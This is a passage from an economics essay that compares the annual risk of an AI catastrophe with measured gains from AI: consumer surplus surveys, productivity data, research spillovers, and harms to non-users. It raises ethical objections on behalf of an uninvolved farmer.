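The comparison so far allows a large enough gain to some people to outweigh any loss to others. In the reference case, an American farmer who never uses AI still has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of dying in an AI catastrophe. By the usual measure, avoiding that risk is worth $1,000 a year to her. Nobody asked for her consent, and if the catastrophe happens, nobody will survive to compensate her family. It seems wrong to tell her that the risk is acceptable because other people benefit from AI.

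People seem to treat imposed risks differently from chosen ones. Chauncey Starr's 1969 paper "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" compared deaths per hour of exposure with the average benefit per person for a range of activities. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones, according to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*.

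Starr used the risks that society had tolerated in the past to infer what risks people accept. This inference is weak because people may not have known about a risk or may have had no way to refuse it. His figure also compares levels of risk, not the amounts of money people would want for bearing them, so it doesn't justify multiplying the value of a statistical life by 1,000.

But it does point to a weakness in the charge. Shulman and Thornley note that US agencies base the value of a life mainly on the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs. Unlike the farmer, those workers chose the risk and are paid for it. A better measure for her may be willingness to accept, which is the least compensation she would take to bear the risk. If that were $2,000 a year for her and every other American, the charge would double to $680 billion.

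Paying users do not bear the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe voluntarily either, because cancelling their subscriptions would remove almost none of it. Unlike the farmer, though, they get something in return for it.

#### The contractualist objection

Contractualism is the view that we should follow rules that we could justify to each person. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out its best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in which an act is wrong if it breaks rules that no one could reasonably reject. Each person objects on her own behalf, and small gains to many people don't add up to outweigh a very large loss to one, so a billion people's convenience would not justify a rule under which one person would lose her life.

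Taken strictly, this would forbid too much. Air travel saves passengers time, but planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground. If those deaths always outweighed the convenience to each passenger, air travel would be wrong, along with most driving and construction.

One option is to judge a rule by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but choosing it seems permissible because it gives every child better prospects.

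The farmer may be worse off than the children, because each child who bears the risk also gets the benefit, while she may get very little.

#### Two replies, and what they offer the farmer

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis reply that every large policy has losers. If each person could veto any risk to herself, almost nothing would be possible. A ban on AI would also impose a risk without consent, for instance on a patient who would die without a drug that AI could help discover. Although the farmer loses from this policy, she will gain from other policies, so most people benefit overall over time.

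I might object in her place that this reply is about averages, and the total could be positive even if she gains little or loses. The point about the patient is stronger, although many people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to rescue someone from an old one.

The other reply is that AI may benefit her even if she never uses it. Suppose AI speeds up medical research enough to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 5,000. That reduction is twice the risk of catastrophe, so she is safer with AI than without it, and on Frick's approach she has no complaint. But if her only benefit is slightly cheaper groceries, worth $300 a year, she is $700 a year worse off, however much other people gain.

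The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a related condition in 2003. He argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic may qualify, since most people who face danger from other drivers also drive or depend on deliveries. AI would qualify only if its benefits spread well beyond its users.

A charge could help to meet this condition. The welfare test ignores the charge, but who receives the money matters a great deal to the farmer. If the government collected the American charge and divided it equally, everyone would get back the $1,000 a year that the risk costs them. OpenAI and Anthropic could not pay that from current sales, which are only $385 per American. Compensation is also not the same as consent, because some people would refuse the risk at any price.

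Without such a payment, no consumer surplus counts as a benefit to the farmer, so AI would have to bring her external benefits worth at least $1,000 a year for her to come out ahead.

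## How much do users gain beyond what they pay?

The best evidence comes from asking users how much money they would want in return for going without AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used this method in *What is Generative AI Worth?* to estimate that Americans' consumer surplus from AI was $172 billion a year in March 2026. A later update puts it at $183 billion, just over half of the American charge in the reference case.

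### How the survey works

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded anyone who had never used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. After removing unreliable responses, they had samples of 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for a month in exchange for a sum of money. They picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Each person saw only one offer and answered yes or no, so nobody had to come up with their own price for AI.

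One person's answer reveals little, but the answers together trace out a demand curve. If 60% of the people offered $50 accept it, then about 60% of users value a month of AI at $50 or less. To join up the seven points, the researchers fitted a logit curve, a standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no choices:

share accepting offer p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α and β are chosen to fit the answers as closely as possible. The median valuation, the offer that half of users would accept, is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals from $0 to $500. This works because a user who values AI at $80 a month refuses every offer below $80, adding 80 one-dollar steps to the area. The researchers stopped at $500 because they made no higher offer.

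Finally, they multiplied the mean by 12 months and by the number of users. They estimated the number of users by taking the share of adults who use generative AI from a separate set of surveys and multiplying it by the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Share of adults who use generative AI | 48% | 56% |
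| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Subtracting the price of subscriptions is unnecessary because someone who gives up AI also stops paying for it, and should consider that saving when deciding whether to accept.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two different medians for 2025, $3.39 in their results table and $2.27 in parts of their text. This discrepancy doesn't affect the totals, which are calculated from the mean.

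The $183 billion figure is for July 2026 and comes from the project's tracker, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. It is 58% higher than a year earlier. Between March and July, the total grew only because more people were using AI, as the average valuation fell slightly.

An older estimate of $97 billion in consumer surplus for 2024 still circulates, though the newer surveys have replaced it. Collis and Brynjolfsson publicized it in a Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), and compared it with about $7 billion of American revenue. According to Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, the estimate also used a mean, $98 a month, with 82.3 million users.

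### The total depends on a few high valuations

The median user would give up AI for a month for about $11, but the mean valuation is eleven times as high. The blogger stevenc81 points out in *What AI is actually worth* that if every user had the median valuation, the total would be only $16 billion a year.

That doesn't make $16 billion a better estimate. If nine people value a product at $10 each and a tenth person values it at $1,000, together they would lose $1,090 without it, but multiplying the median by ten gives $100. The mean is the right number for a total, but here it depends on the answers that are hardest to trust.

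Of the people offered $500, 12% refused. The researchers spread seven offers across 1,908 people, so about 270 saw that offer and perhaps 33 turned it down. If 12% of users value AI at exactly $500 a month, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean. Nearly half of the $172 billion therefore rests on the answers of a few dozen people.

The cut-off matters just as much. The published median and mean are enough to reconstruct the curve approximately (β is about 0.41), and the total can then be worked out for other cut-offs:

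| Highest valuation allowed | Mean per month | Surplus per year, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 (the published choice) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

Without a cut-off, the mean would be infinite, because the share of users who refuse the offer falls too slowly as the offer rises. Estimating the total from the data therefore requires deciding how to treat the highest valuations.

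Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider $500 a conservative choice, since some users surely value AI at more than that. A programmer who earns her living with it might well. But some people may have refused $500 because they disliked the question or didn't believe the offer. The reconstructed curve also has about 17% of users refusing $500, when only 12% did, which suggests that the curve is too high near the top.

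### Would people do what they said?

Nobody in the survey received money or lost access to AI. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias, and often find that people overstate what they would pay when they don't have to.

When people are asked how much they would need to be paid to give something up, they may instead understate its value. In earlier work on Facebook, valuations were 3.5 times higher when the researchers held people to their choices, according to Collis. Saying you would quit for $50 is easier than doing it. If AI were similar, the surplus would be much larger than $183 billion. But Facebook may be a special case, because quitting it cuts people off from their friends.

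Surveys about AI can also use real stakes. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models, knowing that the researchers would pick one model at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing that model could buy the subscription at that price, and anyone who bid less got nothing. Bids didn't affect the price, so participants had no reason to bid more or less than the subscription was worth to them.

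#### Accepting money and paying it

In *PRISM-X*, people reported what they would pay for AI, while in the Stanford survey they reported what they would accept to give it up. The second amount is usually higher, partly because people dislike losses and partly because their money is limited. For example, a person might refuse $100 to give up AI for a month but also be unwilling to pay $100 to get it back.

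Stevenc81 cites a 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, which found that people on average wanted about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay for it. Dividing by seven cuts the $172 billion to about $25 billion. For ordinary private goods, however, the ratio in that review was only about three to one, which would leave $57 billion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend their choice of measure by saying that users already have these tools. This seems right if the question is whether to take AI away, but then the damages should be measured the same way. That could put damages well above $1,000 a year per person, as with the farmer who never uses AI. Measuring only the benefits this way would tilt the comparison in AI's favor.

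#### Why so few people pay

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined credit and debit card records covering 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, and nearly all of them were on plans costing $30 a month or less. Stevenc81 argues that if the typical user valued AI at $124.50 a month, far more people would pay $20 for it.

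This objection is weaker than it looks. The typical user values AI at about $11. But someone who values AI at $300 a month will still refuse to pay $20 if the free version gives her $290 of that value. Her refusal shows only that upgrading is worth less than $20 to her.

The card records do suggest that the Stanford survey may have sampled too many regular users, which would make the total too high. If 2.9% of consumers pay and a little over half of adults use AI, about 5% of users pay. In the survey, 25.5% of respondents had a paid subscription. Part of the gap arises because the survey also counted employer-paid subscriptions. But people who take surveys online probably also use AI more than other users do, and regular users report much higher valuations. Their median was $36.90 a month above that of infrequent users, whereas a paid subscription made a difference of only $2.90.

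#### Substitutes

Stevenc81 would also halve the estimate to allow for Google Search, Wikipedia and other alternatives to AI. This seems to be a mistake. Respondents knew they would still have those alternatives, so their answers should already reflect them.

After several corrections of this kind, stevenc81 estimates about $25 billion, with a plausible range of $5 billion to $60 billion. The upper part of that range is easier to defend than the lower part because the corrections for outliers, substitutes and loss aversion overlap.

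### Using AI because everyone else does

The survey asked people to give up AI while everyone else kept it. If AI stopped, everyone would lose it at once, and for some uses that difference matters.

In "When Product Markets Become Collective Traps" (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it. But the same students would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. Much of TikTok's apparent value came from their dislike of missing out, so a standard survey would record a large benefit to people who would on the whole prefer that TikTok didn't exist.

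AI could work the same way wherever people compete. Suppose a hundred applicants for a job each spend $20 worth of effort polishing their applications with AI. Anyone who gave it up while the others kept it would be at a disadvantage, and might want $200 to do so. If none of them had it, the same person would probably get the job, and they would all save the effort. Students whose grades depend on their class rank may be in a similar position.

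Most reported uses look less competitive than that. In the March survey, 83.5% of respondents used AI to find information and about 55% for practical guidance. Someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap loses nothing if her neighbor also asks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't ask what people would want if everyone gave up AI together, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Comparing surplus with revenue

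Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users get far more from AI than its developers do. The $172 billion surplus is twelve times the figure they compare it with, $14.2 billion of global revenue in 2025, which they describe at one point as revenue from consumers.

The $14.2 billion is the market research firm Gartner's (2025) forecast of worldwide spending on generative AI models. It doesn't separate consumers from businesses, and Gartner's commentary is about spending by organizations. A year later, Gartner (2026) put the same category at $13.0 billion for 2025 and $28.3 billion for 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned nearly that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the category can include only part of what AI developers sell.

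Comparing the surplus with the two companies' combined run rate of $131 billion has the opposite problem, because much of that revenue comes from businesses, whose gains the survey mostly leaves out. Egan and colleagues report that consumers accounted for about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026 and about 20% of Anthropic's. At those shares, the two companies now earn about $46 billion a year from consumers.

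The surplus of $183 billion is four times that revenue, down from twelve times in the original comparison. But the surplus covers only the United States, while the revenue is worldwide. Using only American revenue would raise the ratio.

### What business users gain

The evidence on what firms gain is less direct, and most of it concerns workers' time.

In a 2026 European Central Bank survey of workers in 11 euro area countries, 52% used AI at work, and the median user saved three hours a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026). Programmers saved almost eight hours, but only about 8% of workers used AI to write or fix code. Across all workers, including those who don't use AI, the saving was about 3.8% of working hours.

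American workers give similar accounts. About 55% use AI on the job, according to Census Bureau data in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and estimated a productivity gain of about 5% (The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*). The bank's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes AI use at work as "widespread but shallow".

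American employers spend roughly $15 trillion a year on pay and benefits, so every 1% of working time costs them about $150 billion. If Americans saved 3.8% of their working hours and used all of that time productively, the gain would be about $570 billion a year, more than the American charge.

But workers may not use the time they save productively. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers and asked separately about time and output. Those who had used AI in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time, which comes to 1.4% across the whole workforce. Time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the saved time as leisure on the job.

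Leisure is a real gain for workers, though not for their firms, but the Stanford survey's $183 billion total may already include it. Nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work, and someone who finishes her reports an hour early thanks to AI would presumably want more money to give up AI. Adding the value of that hour to the total would then count it twice.

National statistics avoid this problem because they measure output. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that AI has so far added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to American productivity growth, according to *AI ökar tempot*, from the Swedish business site Realtid. In an economy of about $29 trillion, that is worth $72–145 billion a year. Firms must pay for the AI out of this gain, so their surplus would be smaller.

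Even this estimate is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Brynjolfsson, who is more optimistic, estimates that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average rate of the previous decade, and believes that firms are starting to benefit from their earlier investments in AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* says that spending on AI data centers may explain much of the growth. It adds that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, which is also relevant to his consumer estimates.

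In an October 2025 survey by the Wharton School and GBK Collective, a consultancy, 74% of respondents reported a positive return on generative AI, but only 57% of those at the largest companies did, according to the Belfer Center. These answers may be optimistic because managers are often judging projects they chose. The answers also don't include the size of the return, so business surplus can't be calculated from them.

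### The rest of the world

There is no comparable estimate for the whole world. Collis and his colleagues valued ten digital goods, which did not include generative AI, at a total of $2.5 trillion a year across several countries. The United States accounted for $1.29 trillion of that and Romania for $13 billion.

If AI's benefits followed the same pattern, the other countries in that study would together gain roughly $170 billion a year, slightly less than the United States. That figure is a guess based on other products, and it leaves out countries the study didn't cover.

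The gap in the evidence matters because most of the people at risk live outside the United States. Even if lives worldwide are valued at an average of $2 million, the reference risk costs the world $1.6 trillion a year. Americans gain $183 billion a year, so people elsewhere would have to gain more than $1.4 trillion a year, or about $185 each, for the total gain to match that cost.

### The break-even probability

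For Americans alone, a surplus of $183 billion gives a break-even probability of 0.0054% a year, or about 1 in 19,000, and the reference risk is almost twice that.

| Estimate of American consumer surplus | Surplus per year | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, divided by seven | $25 billion | 0.0007% |
| March 2026, divided by three | $57 billion | 0.0017% |
| March 2026, with a $200 cut-off | $89 billion | 0.0026% |
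| March 2026, as published | $172 billion | 0.0051% |
| July 2026, as published | $183 billion | 0.0054% |
| March 2026, with a $1,000 cut-off | $280 billion | 0.0082% |

None of these estimates reaches the reference risk of 0.01%, though the highest comes close. They count only what users gain as individuals. Adding producer surplus, any further gains to businesses and any external benefits would raise the break-even probability.

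### The cost of a delay

A delay would cost users only the growth it postpones, not the whole $183 billion.

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the surplus grew by $67 billion. If it keeps growing by that amount every year and a policy delays all growth by four months, the surplus will reach each later level four months late. It will then be a third of a year's growth lower than it would have been, a loss of about $22 billion a year. The first year's loss is smaller, about $19 billion, because the gap takes four months to open. The loss continues until growth slows and the delayed path catches up.

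In the reference case, that loss equals about 7% of the American charge. A four-month delay would therefore be worthwhile for Americans if it cut the annual risk from 0.01% to below about 0.0093% for as long as the loss lasted.

Unlike the survey results, this is a projection, and other assumptions give different answers. If the surplus kept growing by 58% a year, the same delay would cost about $26 billion a year at today's level of use, and more as the surplus grew. If it grew only as fast as it did between March and July 2026, the cost would be about $11 billion a year. These figures exclude losses to businesses.

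The estimate also assumes that a delay stops every source of growth. Some growth comes from people trying AI for the first time or finding new uses for it, and both could continue without new models. From July 2025 to March 2026, when valuations were rising, new users alone accounted for about $20 billion of the $56 billion increase. From March to July, they accounted for the entire increase. A policy that delayed only new models would probably cost users less than $22 billion a year.

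### Withholding a single model

If only one developer holds back a new model, the loss should be even smaller, and it lasts only until another developer matches the model.

Consumers seem to regard competing AI services as close alternatives to one another. Egan and colleagues find that people have much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI in general, and increasingly treat the services as substitutes. Across the major providers, only 20% to 45% of paying customers stay for a year, and more of them switch when a developer releases a major new model. In the Stanford survey, respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude users did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI.

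The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business describes a study of app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and the study found little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. If launches attract people who would otherwise not use AI, withholding one could deprive users of more value than the switching evidence suggests. But downloads are a weak measure of value, and companies may choose to launch products when interest in AI is already growing.

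How long the loss lasts depends on how quickly others catch up. Egan and colleagues note that the capabilities of the leading developers' models have so far converged. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average.

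Suppose the withheld model would have been worth $22 billion a year more to Americans than the best alternative, the same amount that four months of growth adds across the whole industry. If a rival matched it after three months, users would lose about $5.5 billion in total. If the whole industry were delayed by four months, they would lose $22 billion every year until growth slowed.

Even $5.5 billion is probably too high for most models, because it assumes that everyone who would benefit gets the new model immediately. Many people use free versions, which often run on older or smaller models. But a few users, such as a laboratory working on a problem that no other model can solve, may need the best model and could lose a great deal in three months.

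Open-weight models can also catch up on tests without being widely used. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI used open-weight models. Their share has recently grown a lot on services that route requests to the cheapest suitable model, but those services mainly attract technically skilled customers. For most people, the realistic replacement for a withheld model is another company's chatbot.

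The three-month lag could also grow if the leader held back its model. Followers often learn from the leader's models, for example by training on their outputs, and they would have less to copy if nobody could use the new one. Users would then wait longer for an equivalent, but any danger from that level of capability would also arrive later.

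## How much benefit reaches people who neither sell nor use AI?

The $183 billion a year that American users gain is $157 billion short of the American charge. Producer surplus and the gains of business customers could fill part of that gap, as could external benefits, such as when a patient gets a drug that AI helped to discover. Economists have good evidence that research in general brings large gains to outsiders, but it is much less clear how far that evidence applies to AI. The survey figures also already include some of those gains.

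### Which gains are external?

The clearest external benefits are ideas that other people use without paying for them. A developer may publish a cheaper way to train models, and a hospital software company may then copy it. A scientist may solve a problem with a chatbot's help and publish the answer. A programmer may use a chatbot to fix free software that millions of people run.

Lower prices are harder to classify. Suppose AI saves a supermarket $1 million a year, and competition forces it to pass the saving on to shoppers. The farmer who never uses AI now pays less for food, which counts toward the $1,000 a year she needs to come out ahead. But a study of what businesses gain from AI would already include that $1 million, so adding it to the national total as an external benefit would count it twice. If the supermarket cut prices without saving anything, the cut would only transfer money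 from the supermarket to its shoppers.

The wages and taxes that developers pay don't qualify either, since they are costs of supply and transfers.

### How little innovators keep

In "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy" (2004), William Nordhaus, who also worked on the air pollution study, estimated how much of the value of innovations goes to the innovators. Schumpeterian profits are what a firm earns from an innovation beyond a normal return on its investment. Nordhaus used data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of each productivity gain went into profits instead of lower prices.

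He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and that these profits then shrink by about 20% a year as rivals catch up. If an innovation saves $100 a year forever, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, while the $100 continues. Over the innovation's whole life, the capture share is roughly

capture share = 7% × r / (r + 20%)

where r is the discount rate. A rate of 9% gives 2.2%, which is Nordhaus's published figure, often quoted loosely as 2 to 3%. A rate of 5% would give 1.4%.

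The 2.2% refers to profits above a normal return, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money in the third quarter of 2026, so dividing their revenue by 2.2% does not give the total value of AI. Doing so with their combined run rate of $131 billion would wrongly put that value at $6 trillion a year, about a fifth of the American economy.

Most of the other 97.8% goes to customers, not to third parties. Customers gain first because the innovator cuts its prices and later because imitators offer the same thing for less. The Stanford survey covered all AI tools, including the imitators', so its total already reflects these gains. The total leaves out people who benefit without using AI, and the 97.8% figure doesn't show how large their share is.

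### What a year of research is worth

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the value of research to society as a whole. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who calculated how much to spend on AI safety.) They imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but it reaches every later level of productivity a year late. The ratio of benefits to costs is

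ρ = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the growth in income per person that a year of research produces, r is the discount rate, and x / y is research spending as a share of GDP. For the United States, g is 1.8% and x / y is 2.7%. At a discount rate of 5%, losing 1.8% of income every year forever is equivalent to losing 36% of one year's income today. Dividing 36% by 2.7% gives $13.30 of benefit for each $1 of research.

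The advantage of this method is that it includes failed projects and cancels out sales that one firm takes from another. Case studies of successful inventions do neither. Its weakness is that it credits all growth to formal research, which Jones and Summers test by changing one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
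| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Firms' net investment is also a cost of innovation | $5.30 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker is a cost | $4.00 |
| Official inflation is 0.65 points a year too high | $18.10 |

If half of productivity growth needed no investment, even the $4.00 would fall only to $2.00. Jones and Summers consider $5 conservative, and say that accounting for mismeasured inflation or better health could raise it to $10 or $20.

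The $5 includes the innovator's profits and overlaps with consumer surplus, so not all of it is external benefit. It also arrives over many years. At a discount rate of 5%, a benefit worth $5 today is equivalent to 25 cents a year forever, so 25 cents is the figure to compare with an annual charge.

The thought experiment also implies that a one-year halt to all innovation would cost a $29 trillion economy about $520 billion a year. A halt to frontier AI alone would cost an unknown fraction of that.

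Other countries also gain, because ideas and products cross borders. Jones and Summers expect the benefits to take longer to reach developing countries, which adopt many technologies later. A catastrophe would reach those countries at the same time as everyone else.

### What one firm's research does for others

Firm-level evidence comes closer to isolating external benefits. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) distinguishes two effects of a firm's research on other firms. Firms working on similar technology can learn from it, while firms selling to the same customers may lose business.

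One study measured how close firms are in technology by comparing the kinds of patents they hold, and how closely they compete by comparing the industries they sell in. Two firms may spend more on research at the same time because their field looks promising, which would make it seem that one is learning from the other. To account for this, the study used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which alter research spending for unrelated reasons. It found that the return on research to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

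Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. Their estimates imply that each extra $1 in a firm's stock of research has three effects on annual output:

- 3.5 cents of new output at the firm itself
- 10.1 cents of output that the firm takes from its rivals
- 54.2 cents of new output at firms with similar technology

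The firm gains 13.6 cents, including what it takes from rivals. Society gains 57.7 cents, which excludes the firm's gain from rivals because their loss cancels it out. Everyone other than the firm gains 44.1 cents on balance. In the original study, the estimated returns were 55.0% to society and 20.7% to the firm.

If AI developers had built up, for example, $100 billion of research and followed the same pattern, outsiders would gain about $44 billion a year, or 13% of the American charge. Some of those outsiders would be rival AI developers, and the survey already covers what their users gain.

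The 44 cents is a rough average because the calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and equally connected. When Lucking and colleagues relied on the tax changes, the estimated benefit to other firms' market value fell by two-thirds, but the effect on productivity, which the 57.7 cents depends on, persisted.

### Does frontier AI fit the pattern?

Frontier AI could bring larger spillovers than most research does. Jones and Summers group machine learning with electricity and the computer as innovations whose effects spread so widely that studies of single firms and industries may miss them. If AI speeds up research itself, the gains could be larger still, though that is a projection.

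There are also reasons to expect smaller external benefits. Developers spend heavily on computing for models that they replace within months, and the return in Jones and Summers's table falls sharply once equipment costs are included. Several developers train similar models at about the same time, so they duplicate some of each other's work. Outsiders also can't learn much from methods that a company keeps secret.

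A bigger problem is that the money and people working on AI could be used elsewhere. Suppose that stopping frontier AI moved $100 billion of research into medicine and clean energy, where spillovers were also 44 cents on the dollar. Outsiders would then lose nothing on average. The benefit to weigh against the risk is therefore AI's spillovers minus those of the research that would replace it, and this difference could be positive or negative.

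Jones and Summers argue that an extra dollar of research may earn about as much as the average dollar, partly because investors are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. That supports spending more on research in general, but it doesn't show that AI is a better use of the money than the alternatives.

### Estimates for AI itself

Most available figures on AI measure activity or savings to users. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), writing in Nature, examined 41 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics under study was about 5% narrower. Many of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, and productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Extra papers do little for outsiders unless they contain useful results.

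Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching from closed models to cheaper open-weight models that perform as well. This potential saving would go to people who use AI, and much of it would be a transfer from the companies that sell closed models.

### Who discovered ART?

A single discovery is just as hard to value. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model, Claude, had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a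 closer look, work that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months.

One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. One gene codes for a known enzyme and the other for a mystery protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the system ART, and nobody yet knows what it does. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so only the wider system around it is claimed as new.

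A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude (The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026)). His group had studied the system for four years without publishing, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. He asked whether Claude had reached the result through its own reasoning or with help from his group's work.

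Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to such records. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of the training data, but the welfare test depends more on when the world would have learned about ART without Claude than on who was first. Suppose ART leads to a medical tool worth $1 billion a year forever, or about $33 billion today at a 3% discount rate. If the Copenhagen group would have published a year later, and everything that followed would also have been delayed by a year, Claude contributed about $1 billion of that $33 billion.

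That contribution would be real even if Claude had drawn on Mestre's work, because unpublished results are of little use to anyone else. The credit his group lost would be a transfer to Anthropic. There could be further harm if scientists reacted by keeping their work away from AI tools or sharing less with one another.

All of this assumes ART turns out to be useful. Anthropic's announcement mentions the heat-resistant enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring that made modern DNA copying possible. That is a famous success, and the average benefit from all the odd enzymes biologists have found would be much lower.

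### Harms to outsiders

Several of these estimates rely on GDP, which can rise when people are worse off. If AI makes phone scams more convincing and a family pays $5 a month for an app that blocks them, GDP goes up by $60 a year, even though the family is at best as safe as it was before.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu worked through a larger example, in which new AI tasks make money by harming people, such as by manipulating them online. He took his numbers from the study of students who used TikTok. On average across TikTok and Instagram, the students wanted $53 to leave a platform on their own for a month and would have paid $19 for everyone to leave together.

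Acemoglu treated the $53 as an increase in GDP and the $19 as a loss of welfare. If harmful AI tasks raised GDP by 2%, welfare would fall by 2% × 19/53, or 0.72%. In a $29 trillion economy, this would raise output by $580 billion and reduce welfare by about $210 billion. This is an illustration using figures from social media, and nobody has measured how much of AI's output is harmful in this way.

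AI can also harm people who avoid it by filling the places where they look for things. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model a market for digital content, such as articles or pictures, in which a buyer's gain is

U = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, q is the item's quality, and p is its price. The last term is the effort of searching through clutter, which grows with the amount of AI content, D. β measures how much clutter bothers buyers, and η sets the scale. The term applies to every buyer, including those who only want work made by people.

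Suppose a reader values a human-made article at 2 and pays 0.5 for it, and that η and D are both 1. Without AI content, she gains 1.5. If β is 0.5, clutter reduces that gain by 0.35 and she still buys. If β is 2.5, clutter would reduce it by 1.73, which is more than her entire gain, so she leaves the market.

Zhang and Zhang conclude that when β is above some threshold, making AI cheaper reduces total welfare even though prices fall. At a β of 0.5, welfare keeps rising as AI content spreads, while at 2.5 or more it falls sharply. At values in between, welfare rises at first and then falls as AI content spreads. They recommend a Pigouvian tax on the volume of AI content.

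The model shows that such harm is possible but doesn't measure its size. Its β is not in dollars, and Zhang and Zhang tuned their simulation so that some human creators, but not all, would survive. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI search tools might help readers filter out clutter.

Other people's use of AI has both burdened and helped the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data. In January 2026, they ended their rewards for reports of security flaws, largely because they were receiving so many worthless AI-written reports. A few months earlier, they had fixed dozens of genuine bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools.

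Pollution is easier to price. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024) projected that air pollution linked to American data centers could cause more than $20 billion a year in health damage by the end of the decade. That is an upper estimate, and it includes data centers that do work other than AI.

### Is there a credible net total?

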